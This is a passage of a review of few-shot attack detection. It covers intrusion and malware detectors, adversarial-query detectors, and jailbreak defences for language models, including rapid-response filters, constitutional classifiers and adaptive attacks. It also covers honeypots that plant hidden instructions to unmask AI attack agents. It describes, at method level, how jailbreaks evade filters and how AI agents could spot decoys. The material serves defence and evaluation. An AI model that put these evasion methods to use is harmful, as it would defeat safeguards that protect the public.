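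Li and colleagues compared it with their own detector, which first matches network traffic with system log entries recorded within two seconds of it. The detector then trains across many small tasks, giving errors on rare classes more weight. With 30,000 normal samples and 10 thefts, an error on a theft counts 3,000 times as much as an error on a normal sample. Finally, the defender freezes part of the trained model, adds new layers, and trains those on fresh samples from the network it wants to protect. The table shows the share of each kind of traffic that each detector classified correctly.

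| Traffic | FC-Net | Li and colleagues | After local tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.99% | 97.55% | 97.82% |
| Reconnaissance | 96.10% | 95.49% | 96.20% |
| First foothold | 95.32% | 94.46% | 96.11% |
| Movement through the network | 70.04% | 93.12% | 93.98% |
| Data theft | 16.67% | 83.54% | 100.0% |
| All traffic | 96.66% | 96.15% | 97.33% |

FC-Net has a higher overall accuracy than the untuned detector but misses five out of six thefts, so anyone who compared only overall accuracy would choose the wrong detector.

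The perfect score on data theft is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues describe at most 10 such samples, and catching all 10 would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detection rate is above 74 per cent. Data theft was also not new to the detector, because training uses theft samples in the query sets to correct the network. The tuned detector also misclassifies 2.18 per cent of normal traffic, or about 650 false alarms in 30,000 normal records.

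The paper's F1 scores add almost nothing, because in nearly every case the score equals A / (2 − A), where A is the accuracy in the same row. A real F1 score depends on the number of false alarms, which that accuracy alone does not determine. The paper's formula for precision also mistakenly counts correctly classified normal cases in the denominator instead of false alarms.

Similar doubts about what "few-shot" means apply to other detectors. Yu and Bian (2020), in *An Intrusion Detection Method Using Few-Shot Learning*, trained on less than 1 per cent of NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion dataset. Although that is a small share, 1 per cent of the training set is still about 1,260 records. Their detector was 92.34 per cent accurate on the full test set and 85.75 per cent accurate on a version without the easiest records. Niknami, Mahzoon and Wu (2024), in *PTN-IDS*, used the nearest-average method,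 partly because earlier studies had found that intrusion detectors perform worse when test data differ from training data.

*Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) trains a detector on three samples at a time. Two belong to the same class and one to another, and training moves the first two closer together in the embedding and the third further away. The paper reports that the detector works well with few malicious samples in comparisons with anomaly detectors and networks that learn from pairs. It acknowledges that it did not compare the detector with nearest-average classification or MAML, the most obvious few-shot alternatives.

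### Five samples of a new malware family

*Phantomware* (2026) tests how MalConv, a malware detector, performs at the start of a new campaign. MalConv is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The experimenters trained it on five samples from one malware family and all their samples from other families, then tested it on ten other samples from the first family. They repeated this for 57 families, each time with about 44,500 malicious programs in the training set.

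MalConv caught all ten samples in each of 34 families and missed between one and nine in each of the other 23. Overall, it must have caught roughly 65 to 95 per cent of the samples, but in the worst family it caught only one in ten. An attacker who could choose between families would care only about that one. It is also unclear how much the five samples contributed, because the detector may already have learned most of what it needed for the 34 easy families from 44,500 other malicious programs.

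*Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) identifies a program's family from its strings, such as readable text inside the file. For 13 of the families in its results, the first guess was right 20 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 0 to 80 per cent. Adding a language model's reasoning changed none of these scores. However, the scores are all multiples of 20 per cent, as they would be with five test samples per family, so a small improvement wouldn't have shown up. The figures also don't measure how well the method recognises that a program is malicious, which is much easier than naming its family.

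### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Some detectors get their few examples from the attack in progress. An attacker who can't see inside an image classifier often searches for an image it will misclassify by sending many slightly different versions of one picture. A *query-history detector* records each query and raises an alarm when a new query closely resembles an earlier one, so it doesn't need past examples of the attack method.

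Blacklight, a detector from 2022, turns each image into a short code and compares it with the codes of earlier queries from all users. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the code with an embedding from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. The researchers made two edited versions of each training photograph, added small adversarial changes to both, and trained a short extra input to CLIP so that versions of the same photograph would have similar embeddings. When a new query is too similar to a stored one, the system can return its earlier answer, so the attacker learns nothing new.

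Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five image datasets, using 1,000 images from each of two datasets and 100 from each of the other three. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time and used about 17,700 queries on average. The table gives averages over all the tests, including their own measurements of Blacklight.

| Detector | Caught within 3 queries | Caught within 5 queries | Average queries before detection | Successful attacks |
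|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 49% | 50% | 27.1 | 1% |
| AdvQDet | 97% | 99% | 2.7 | 0% |

The first query in most attacks is the original picture, so an alarm at the third query comes almost as early as possible. But detecting an attack that early often makes little difference. One attack on small photographs needed 265 queries without a defence. Blacklight detected it after about seven queries on average, though never within the first five, and no attack succeeded.

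The difference was much larger when the attackers adapted to this kind of detector. Adapted versions of six attacks succeeded against Blacklight 37 to 100 per cent of the time, but never against AdvQDet. In some of these tests Blacklight still raised an alarm within ten queries on average, so an early alarm is not enough if the attacker can keep sending queries. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about their tuned version of CLIP, and report that the detector still raised an alarm within the first five queries.

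Their evidence on false alarms is much thinner. They offer only a mathematical argument that ordinary images are more spread out than an attacker's queries, and they don't measure a false alarm rate. They estimate storage needs for a million users sending 100 queries each, so a new harmless query could match any of 100 million old ones. If even one unrelated pair in a billion were similar enough to match, about one harmless query in ten would set off an alarm. Returning the stored answer would limit the damage, but a user who sent two similar pictures with different correct labels would get a wrong answer.

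Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested Blacklight independently, along with two simpler detectors, each with a memory of 50 queries. In 100 trials against an attacker who knew the classifier's internal workings, Blacklight detected the attack in time 59 times with an ordinary classifier and 93 times with an adversarially trained one. The simplest detector, which measured only the largest change in any pixel, did about as well, with 65 and 94. With no detector, the attacker needed about 7 queries to fool the ordinary classifier and 21 to fool the adversarially trained one. A robust classifier therefore helps a query-history detector by making the attacker send more queries, even if the attacker would eventually fool the classifier. All these detectors have little to match when an attacker sends few or dissimilar queries.

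### Attackers who choose the detector's weakest point

Most of these results are averages over attacks that the experimenters chose. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, ask what happens when the attacker chooses. They study attempts to fool face recognition with things like printed photographs, masks and makeup. An attacker's expected payoff from one method is

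r(1 − p) − fp − c,

where r is the reward for success, p the chance of detection, f the cost of failure and c the cost of the method. Suppose r is 10, f is 5 and both methods available are free. If the detector catches one method 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the payoffs are −3.5 and 1. A rational attacker uses only the second method, and the average detection rate of 75 per cent never matters.

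Khodabakhsh and Akhtar therefore designed a detector for the worst case. One part is trained only on genuine faces, learns what they look like pixel by pixel, and flags improbable ones. The other part is trained on known attacks, with a focus on whichever type it handles worst. The system accepts a face only if it passes both parts.

They tested it on 13 types of attack, leaving each type out of the training data in turn. The results are *equal error rates*, measured at the setting where the share of attacks the detector misses equals the share of genuine faces it wrongly flags. The table's averages cover 11 types, excluding printed photographs and silicone masks, and the last column gives the worst result on any of the 13.

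| Detector | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary (earlier work) | 18.5% | 72.3% |
| CDC (earlier work) | 12.6% | 43.5% |
| LLIG (earlier work) | 10.5% | 28.5% |
| Genuine-face model alone | 18.9% | 27.1% |
| Both parts combined | 14.5% | 27.8% |

Auxiliary and the genuine-face model have nearly the same average error, but a rational attacker would do far better against Auxiliary by using makeup to hide their identity. Combining both parts in the new system raises the average error four points above LLIG's and lowers the worst error by only 0.7 points, which is less than the effect of one genuine video in a test set of 65. A defender who faced both careless and careful attackers might well prefer LLIG.

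A few examples help in the worst case. For the part that trains on attacks, the highest error on any type falls from 33.5 per cent with no examples of that type to 18.3 per cent with five, and to 9.7 per cent when half the videos of the type are available for training. With five examples, the error on fake half masks falls from 27.5 to 6.0 per cent, but the error on replayed videos rises from 12.2 to 16.4 per cent, perhaps by chance.

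This improvement lasts only while the attacker keeps using the type that the defender has learned. A rational attacker will switch to a type that is still unknown, much as the simulated attackers kept finding new openings in a retrained detector. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar also assume that all methods cost the attacker the same and that the attacker knows how often each one fails. A good silicone mask presumably costs far more than a printed photograph, so the worst error may overstate the danger from ordinary fraudsters.

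### Which results hold up

Researchers usually imitate a new attack by leaving some attack types out of training, but the omitted types may resemble the ones that remain. Ma and colleagues tried to keep similar methods on the same side of the split, but one of their test methods, EAD, extends C&W, which they used in training. Such resemblance doesn't seem to explain their results. With five examples, the detector scored 0.920 on a method that shifts parts of the picture and 0.855 on one that turns it into a negative, although both are very unlike the training attacks. It scored only 0.735 on NewtonFool, a subtler method. Detection seems to depend less on how new an attack is than on how visible a trace it leaves.

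A bigger worry is that experimenters already know all the attack types in a laboratory test. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar note that in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best entry had a detection rate of only 65 per cent on videos from unfamiliar generation methods.

Public datasets often lack the rare attacks that few-shot learning is meant to detect. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) starts with 65 malware families and drops every one with fewer than 1,000 samples, which leaves 17. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) keeps the five largest of 240 families so that it can follow each one over time, a sensible choice for studying gradual change. A defender could not use either paper's accuracy to judge performance on a family with five known samples.

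Labels can also be wrong. Li and colleagues give network traffic and log entries the same label if they occur within two seconds of each other, although a busy network can produce both harmless and malicious events in that time. After matching, only 17 of the 642 log samples were abnormal. A few wrong labels among those 17 could change the results considerably, far more than the same number among 30,000 normal samples would.

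The mix of test cases also makes most detectors look better than they would in use. An error rate of about 21 per cent may be tolerable when half the test images are attacks, but the earlier base-rate arithmetic shows that false alarms would far outnumber real attacks if attacks were rare. *MetaAdvDet* could still be useful for sorting images that another system had already flagged. Its advantage over ordinary training doesn't depend on the mix, and is probably its best-supported result. The fall in the biometric detector's worst error after five examples is also fairly convincing, because it concerns the attack types that the detector handled worst. The near-perfect accuracies in intrusion detection are not good evidence that a defender can recognise a rare attack.

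*AdvQDet* has the best evidence that it works against attackers who adapt, because it withstood an evasion strategy that other researchers had devised, but its false-positive rate still needs to be measured on real traffic. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers expect too much when they require a defence to withstand an attacker with implausible knowledge and unlimited attempts. They examine a published attack in which a member of hospital staff hides improper access to patient records. In its partial-knowledge version, the attacker needs accurate information about some 24,700 access requests in a week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would know about only 140.

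## Experiments on blocking language-model jailbreaks from a few examples

The detectors described so far mostly had to learn from the few attacks that the defender caught. A company that runs a language model can also ask a second model to write a thousand more attacks like the one it caught. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter trained on such imitations can block a jailbreak after the defender has seen it succeed once. They proposed this approach because nobody had built a model that resists every jailbreak, and attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

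### One jailbreak and a thousand imitations

The procedure starts with a successful jailbreak. A generating model summarises the trick behind it, then writes a new prompt that uses the same trick to make a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this *proliferation* and attempted it 1,000 times for each kind of attack. The defender then updates its defence, using the new prompts as examples of attacks and ordinary user queries as examples of harmless prompts.

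Their benchmark contains six published attack strategies. Each strategy made 100 harmful requests for the training set and 100 different ones for the main test. Another 100 used an altered version of the strategy, to imitate an attacker who adjusts an old trick to get past a new defence. The experimenters attacked three language models, each with the same filter in front of it to screen prompts, and a fourth model judged which attacks had succeeded. They compared five ways to use the examples:

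- *Fine-tuning* continues the training of the filter, which is itself a language model.
- *Text patterns* come from a language model, which writes them to match the attacks but not a set of known harmless prompts.
- An *embedding classifier* separates attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
- *Few-shot prompting* places the five most similar attacks or imitations in the filter's own prompt.
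- *Reminders*, which a language model writes and tests, go at the end of the user's prompt and tell the main model to keep to its principles.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one real example of each strategy, it cut the share of successful attacks by an average of 99.6 per cent for the original strategies and 93.6 per cent for the altered ones. Text patterns also cut success on the original strategies by a factor of more than 15 after one example. But text patterns and the embedding classifier both lost more of their effect than fine-tuning did when the strategies changed. More real examples generally helped every method.

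With 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy, about 1.3 per cent of attacks got past the fine-tuned filter, counting original and altered strategies together. When the experimenters instead repeated the one real example to make a training set of the same size, about 12 per cent did. The filter therefore benefited from the variety of the examples, not just from more training. Imitations roughly halved the failures of text patterns and the embedding classifier, but barely improved the reminders. The strength of the model generating the imitations mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the fine-tuned filter's failures by about 40 per cent, though they did not fall steadily as the models got stronger, and the other methods hardly changed.

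The filter still has only one real attack of each kind to learn from. The rest of its information comes from what the generating model has already learned about language and harmful requests, which serves as a prior.

A failure rate of 1.3 per cent is still high if an attacker can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success.

Peng and colleagues found that all five methods refused somewhat more harmless prompts than before on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning added very few refusals, partly because they set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep the old refusal rate on the training data. They caution that this filter was also trained on other WildChat prompts, so it may do less well on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

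### What the first example has to provide

Rapid response can't begin until somebody notices a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for instance through slow human review. They hope that most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious users, so that the defender learns of a strategy before it does much harm. An attacker who develops a new strategy privately and uses it once gives the defender no warning. Rapid response is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, and Peng and colleagues think it may be inadequate by itself if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

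Some systems try to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats prompts unlike its training data as possible jailbreaks and learns from them. In its designers' tests, it detected 96 per cent of such prompts and blocked every attack after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on six newer threats. It never adapted to two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the requests were in plain language and its detector did not flag them as unusual. On the other four, it flagged only 20 to 60 per cent of the examples.

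Ming and colleagues extended the same general idea in a system that the security company Sangfor uses in its product. The system looks for prompts whose meaning is far from anything in its training data, but it alerts human reviewers only when at least 30 such prompts form a cluster. An attacker who sends ten would stay below that limit. For new jailbreak techniques, the company relies on people to collect at least 30 examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, which is a more cautious kind of few-shot learning than starting from one example.

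The first example must also be representative of its family of attacks. In the *Rapid Response* benchmark, the defender saw an example of each of the six strategies, and the altered versions kept the basic idea of the originals. The 93.6 per cent reduction is therefore evidence of how the filter handles variations on known attacks, but not of how it would handle a seventh strategy. The experimenters also chose the alterations, so no attacker studied the updated filter and looked for gaps in it. Peng and colleagues recognise that an attacker who knew about rapid response might design attacks to evade it.

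An attacker could let the defender catch an unrepresentative jailbreak, much like the staged examples in a poisoned support set. Even a thousand imitations of that decoy would not resemble the attacker's real jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of each update partly to make such poisoning harder.

Even a genuine, typical example is of little use if the generating model can't imitate it. Peng and colleagues found many failed imitations. One was supposed to use a known trick to ask for instructions for making a weapon, but it asked how to make an emergency warning device from household items. Another encoded its request, as the original attack had, but the encoded text was only a vague question about secure network access. A similar problem seems to explain why the low-resource language attack defeated Ming and colleagues' system twice, since their generating models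 write poorly in such languages.

Failed imitations can also mistrain the filter. If the training set labels a harmless request as an attack because of its style, the filter may learn to block that style whatever the request. This could even raise its benchmark score. The filter would then block people who write in that style for innocent reasons, but they may be too rare in WildChat to affect the measured refusal rate.

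Ming and colleagues guard against this by making half of each batch harmless and disguising harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones. This mattered most for requests framed as role-play. Their original filter caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful ones but flagged 66.9 per cent of the harmless ones. After training, it caught 97.7 per cent and flagged 1.7 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The company produced these figures itself, using its own test set.

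### Rules instead of examples

A defender can also train a filter from a written description of what it wants to block, without waiting for an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a *constitution*, a list of rules that permits, for example, explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model devise further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

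They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The defence is zero-shot in that it needs no example of the next attack, although it draws heavily on earlier ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. None of the 113 attacks they reported got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reached that level of detail on more than six questions.

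The version that produced these results refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version on rules about chemical weapons alone, with a much longer list of permitted content. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to distinguish from chance. They compared it with a general language model given instructions in its prompt, in one case with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused less often and cost less to run. As in *Rapid Response*, training on many synthetic examples worked better than putting a few examples in a prompt.

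In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions, all of them in the last two days. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's jailbreak to be borderline universal.

The earlier test, in which none of 183 people found a universal jailbreak, had not ruled this out. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 1.6 per cent of similar people being able to find one. One person in 339 is 0.3 per cent, which is within that limit. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

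The demonstration was easier for attackers than real use in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a person without the expertise to judge the answer would normally have to try it to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. The two approaches therefore work together, with written rules to block most attacks from the start and rapid response to deal with those that get through.

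### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looked for new weaknesses in the 2025 design and found that it was vulnerable because it classified prompts and answers separately. An answer can look harmless without its prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they then had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage uses the protected model's internal activity, which requires almost no extra computation, and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

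The table shows what paid attackers found in each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
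| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. The final version cost 3.5 per cent as much to run as the first system.

The reductions in refusals and computation are impressive, but the evidence that the final version is the hardest to break is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If testers found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would find one or none about 48 per cent of the time, so these figures can't show that the final version is more robust than the two-stage one. These calculations also assume that attempts are independent,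 but one person may make thousands of similar attempts. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

Paid attackers may also miss vulnerabilities, so the number found depends on who is looking. No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is low enough that most users would never notice it, but the earlier base-rate arithmetic still applies. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get forbidden information, at most one refusal in 50 would be correct. That may be acceptable, because a mistaken refusal denies an innocent user only one answer. But the refusals would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, or for collecting new attacks to learn from without further checks.

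Attackers also get less accurate answers when they use disguises to get past a filter that reads answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a disguise, 49 per cent with the first and 32.3 per cent with the second. This supports the earlier suggestion that attackers find some goals hard to achieve while looking entirely ordinary. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

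### Whether new jailbreaks reuse old parts

A few examples would be much more useful if new jailbreaks were mostly new combinations of old techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a standard set of tests, describes jailbreaks this way. It calls a single technique a primitive and finds that attackers usually combine several. Twenty primitives allow 1,330 different combinations of two or three. A filter that could recognise each primitive in any combination would have to learn only the 20 primitives to cover all 1,330. That would explain why one example of each strategy was so effective in *Rapid Response*, where several of the altered attacks added a familiar disguise to the original strategy or exchanged one disguise for another.

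This is indirect support at best. Attackers build jailbreaks from parts, but a filter trained on the parts may not recognise the combination, since one technique may hide another. The list of primitives is also incomplete, as its compilers acknowledge, and it leaves out attacks that adapt to the target.

Tests with unfamiliar techniques give mixed results. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attack attempts that used techniques and transformations they had not used to vary the training data. Their improved classifiers blocked more than 95 per cent of these attempts, while the model alone blocked 14 per cent. However, the classifier that reads answers did better on this set than the one that reads prompts. It may have succeeded by recognising forbidden information, which stays much the same whichever technique produced it.

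Filters that depend more on the form of the prompt seem to generalise less well. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that leading filters blocked as few as 12 per cent of jailbreaks of kinds absent from their training. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also trained language models directly on successful attacks, but what the models learned did not reliably transfer, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

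Ming and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because they trained their filter on six threats one after another and tested it on all six each time. One threat disguised requests in mathematical symbols. On this threat, the original filter had an F1 score of 58.0 out of 100, with harmful requests as the class to detect. Five rounds of training on other threats, including two other disguises, raised the score only to 68.7. Training on the disguise itself then raised it to 97.0. The filter also scored 92.4 on a separate set of attacks that they reproduced from published work on the same technique. So the filter learned the technique well enough to recognise new instances, but training on two other disguises did not help much with this one.

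Dated collections of attacks would allow a fairer test of jailbreak filters. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, so a tester can train a filter on everything up to a certain day and test it on what came later. Most other collections have no dates, and randomly mixing early and late attacks across training and test data can overstate how well a filter handles new ones. However, even this collection contains only attacks that somebody noticed.

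### Filters tested against attackers who adapt

Most published defences have faced a much easier test than the paid attackers gave Anthropic's classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing a new defence on a fixed list of jailbreaks that worked against earlier models. Its researchers used stronger attacks that adapted to the defence, and got past published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. They add that people also regularly come up with creative attacks, so a defence that withstands an automated search may still fail.

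*Rapid Response* is open to the same criticism, and its results don't show how long the benefit lasts once attackers start responding to the update.

Some newer defences generate their own attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter against an attacking program that keeps adding new strategies to its collection. It reports that the filter caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, and like the simulated attackers discussed earlier, the program may miss strategies that a person would think of. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any particular jailbreak, and trains the defence to push the model back towards refusing. It takes this zero-shot approach because earlier defences of the same type, which learned from a fixed set of known attacks, failed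 on unfamiliar ones.

An attacker who needs thousands of attempts on the provider's own system gives the provider thousands of failed jailbreaks to learn from before one succeeds. As with other attacks, the attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy. They can also avoid it by developing the jailbreak against another company's model, if it then works on the provider's model at the first attempt.

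## Evidence from deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, a defender first has to discover that an attack exists. Records of past incidents can show how long that takes and how much evidence an attack leaves before it is discovered.

### Eighteen flaws that attackers found first

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for past zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before the flaws are publicly disclosed. They used data from customers of the security company Symantec who had agreed to share it, covering about 300 million different program files downloaded to 11 million computers from February 2008 onwards. For flaws in Windows software that had since become public, they looked up the malicious files known to exploit them and searched the download records for those files. A download dated before disclosure indicated a zero-day attack.

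Researchers found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days, with a median of eight months. These figures are probably too low, because two of the attacks appear in the first month of records and may have started earlier.

Most of the attacks reached very few computers before disclosure:

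| Computers reached | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8 |
| 12 to 32 | 6 |
| 102 | 1 |
| 20,000 or more | 3 |

Even a defender who could see all 11 million computers would have had only a few examples of most attacks, and a single company would usually have had none.

The examples were also unlabelled. The researchers found only 177 malicious files, about one in 1.7 million of the files on record, for the 16 flaws other than the two most widespread, which the Conficker and Stuxnet worms exploited. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless file in 100,000 would have produced about 3,000 false alarms. Bilge and Dumitras suggest that systems that treat rarely downloaded files as suspicious could make such attacks less effective, but a file that exists on only three computers may also be a harmless program that somebody wrote for a few colleagues.

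After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of 183 to 85,000. The size of the rise in attacks is uncertain because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, though this probably can't explain the largest increases. Examples therefore became plentiful only once the flaw was public. Many of the new ones probably came from other criminals who reused the exploit, so a detector trained on them would learn to recognise the flaw but not necessarily the original attacker.

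### Ninety zero-days in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts cover only cases that somebody detected and disclosed. Fourteen of the 90 affected routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, which Charrier and colleagues think is an undercount because most such devices can't run the usual detection software. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. For the other 48, a defender could learn about the flaw but not about the attacker's habits.

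The annual count of zero-days can change even if attackers' behaviour doesn't. Zero-days in mobile phones rose from 9 to 15, partly because researchers uncovered more complete chains of flaws than in earlier years. Zero-days in web browsers fell to less than 10 per cent of the total. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding, but the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

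*Dwell time* is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company Mandiant. The median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. In 52 per cent of cases the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43 per cent.

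The 14-day median is for dwell time, which concerns one intruder in one network. Bilge and Dumitras's 312 days run from the first known use of a flaw anywhere to its public disclosure, and many separate intrusions may take place in that time. The two figures therefore don't show that defenders have become 20 times faster since that study.

An intruder's long stay doesn't necessarily give the defender more data. Some intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continued access to network devices, stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If one of these organisations discovers an intruder after 400 days, it has already deleted the logs from roughly the first 300, including any record of how the intruder got in.

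### Decoys that bring in more observations

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that a defender leaves exposed so that attackers reveal their methods. Like the decoy account in the earlier example, it has no legitimate users, so almost every visit is suspicious.

Honeypots can collect a lot of data quickly. *OllamaDrama* (2026) set up four that looked like exposed servers for running language models, two in a commercial data centre and two on a university network. In 84 days, they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 104 per address. The number of addresses is a better guide to the variety of attackers than the number of interactions, though one attacker may use several addresses.

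Honeypots record only attackers who choose to visit them. Bilge and Dumitras considered zero-day attacks too rare to show up in honeypots. They put the price of a new flaw at $5,000 to $250,000, and an attacker who has paid that much has little reason to use it on an unknown server that may be a trap. Honeypots therefore collect much more data on attackers who will attack almost anything than on those who choose their targets carefully.

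### Fourteen suspected AI agents

Rare attackers can be hard to identify even when every visitor is hostile. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for attackers that were language models working autonomously. They set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses and gave some of them sensitive-sounding names. They then used two tests:

1. The server's messages contained hidden instructions for a language model. One asked the visitor to run a secret command that included the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program follows a fixed script and should fail to answer.
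2. A person could also answer, so the researchers measured the response time. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

The timing test can't replace the question, because most ordinary attack programs also respond within 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight passed the first test. One of these eight visitors often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely to be a person. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed totals of 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three that had passed both tests.

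The 14 detections came from only seven addresses. Two of these were nearly identical and accounted for six of the detections, so there may have been six attackers or fewer. The apparent rate of about one in a million is also misleading, because one address made more than 156,000 of the attempts. Attackers who used AI agents could make up a much larger share of all attackers than their share of attempts suggests.

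If ordinary visitors accidentally passed the first test once in a million interactions, about 17 would have passed by December 2025, more than the 14 on record. The real rate is probably lower for the question about the president, since a fixed script would be unlikely to output the name. But nobody has measured the rate, and some visitors may be curious people or other researchers.

The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignores hidden instructions fails the first test and one that reasons for a long time before each command fails the second. In 2026 the security company NebuSec tried direct hidden instructions eight times on an AI attack tool called ARTEX and failed every time, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (2026). Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31 per cent, but even at that rate a decoy using such instructions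 would miss most visits by that tool. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19 per cent of the time otherwise.

### Verifying a rare detection

The port-scan study had no reliable list of scanners to check its results against, and the honeypot project has no list of AI agents. A defender needs several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If one visitor in a million is an agent, and two independent tests each favour the conclusion that a particular visitor is one by 1,000 to 1, the odds that the visitor is an agent are still only about even.

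The strongest evidence is an attack agent's own instructions. Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker tried to use it as the agent's model. The attacker had to send the decoy the agent's full instructions, which described about 74 tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests in all. The instructions leave little doubt about what the agent was built to do, but the decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so it couldn't show how well the attacks would have worked.

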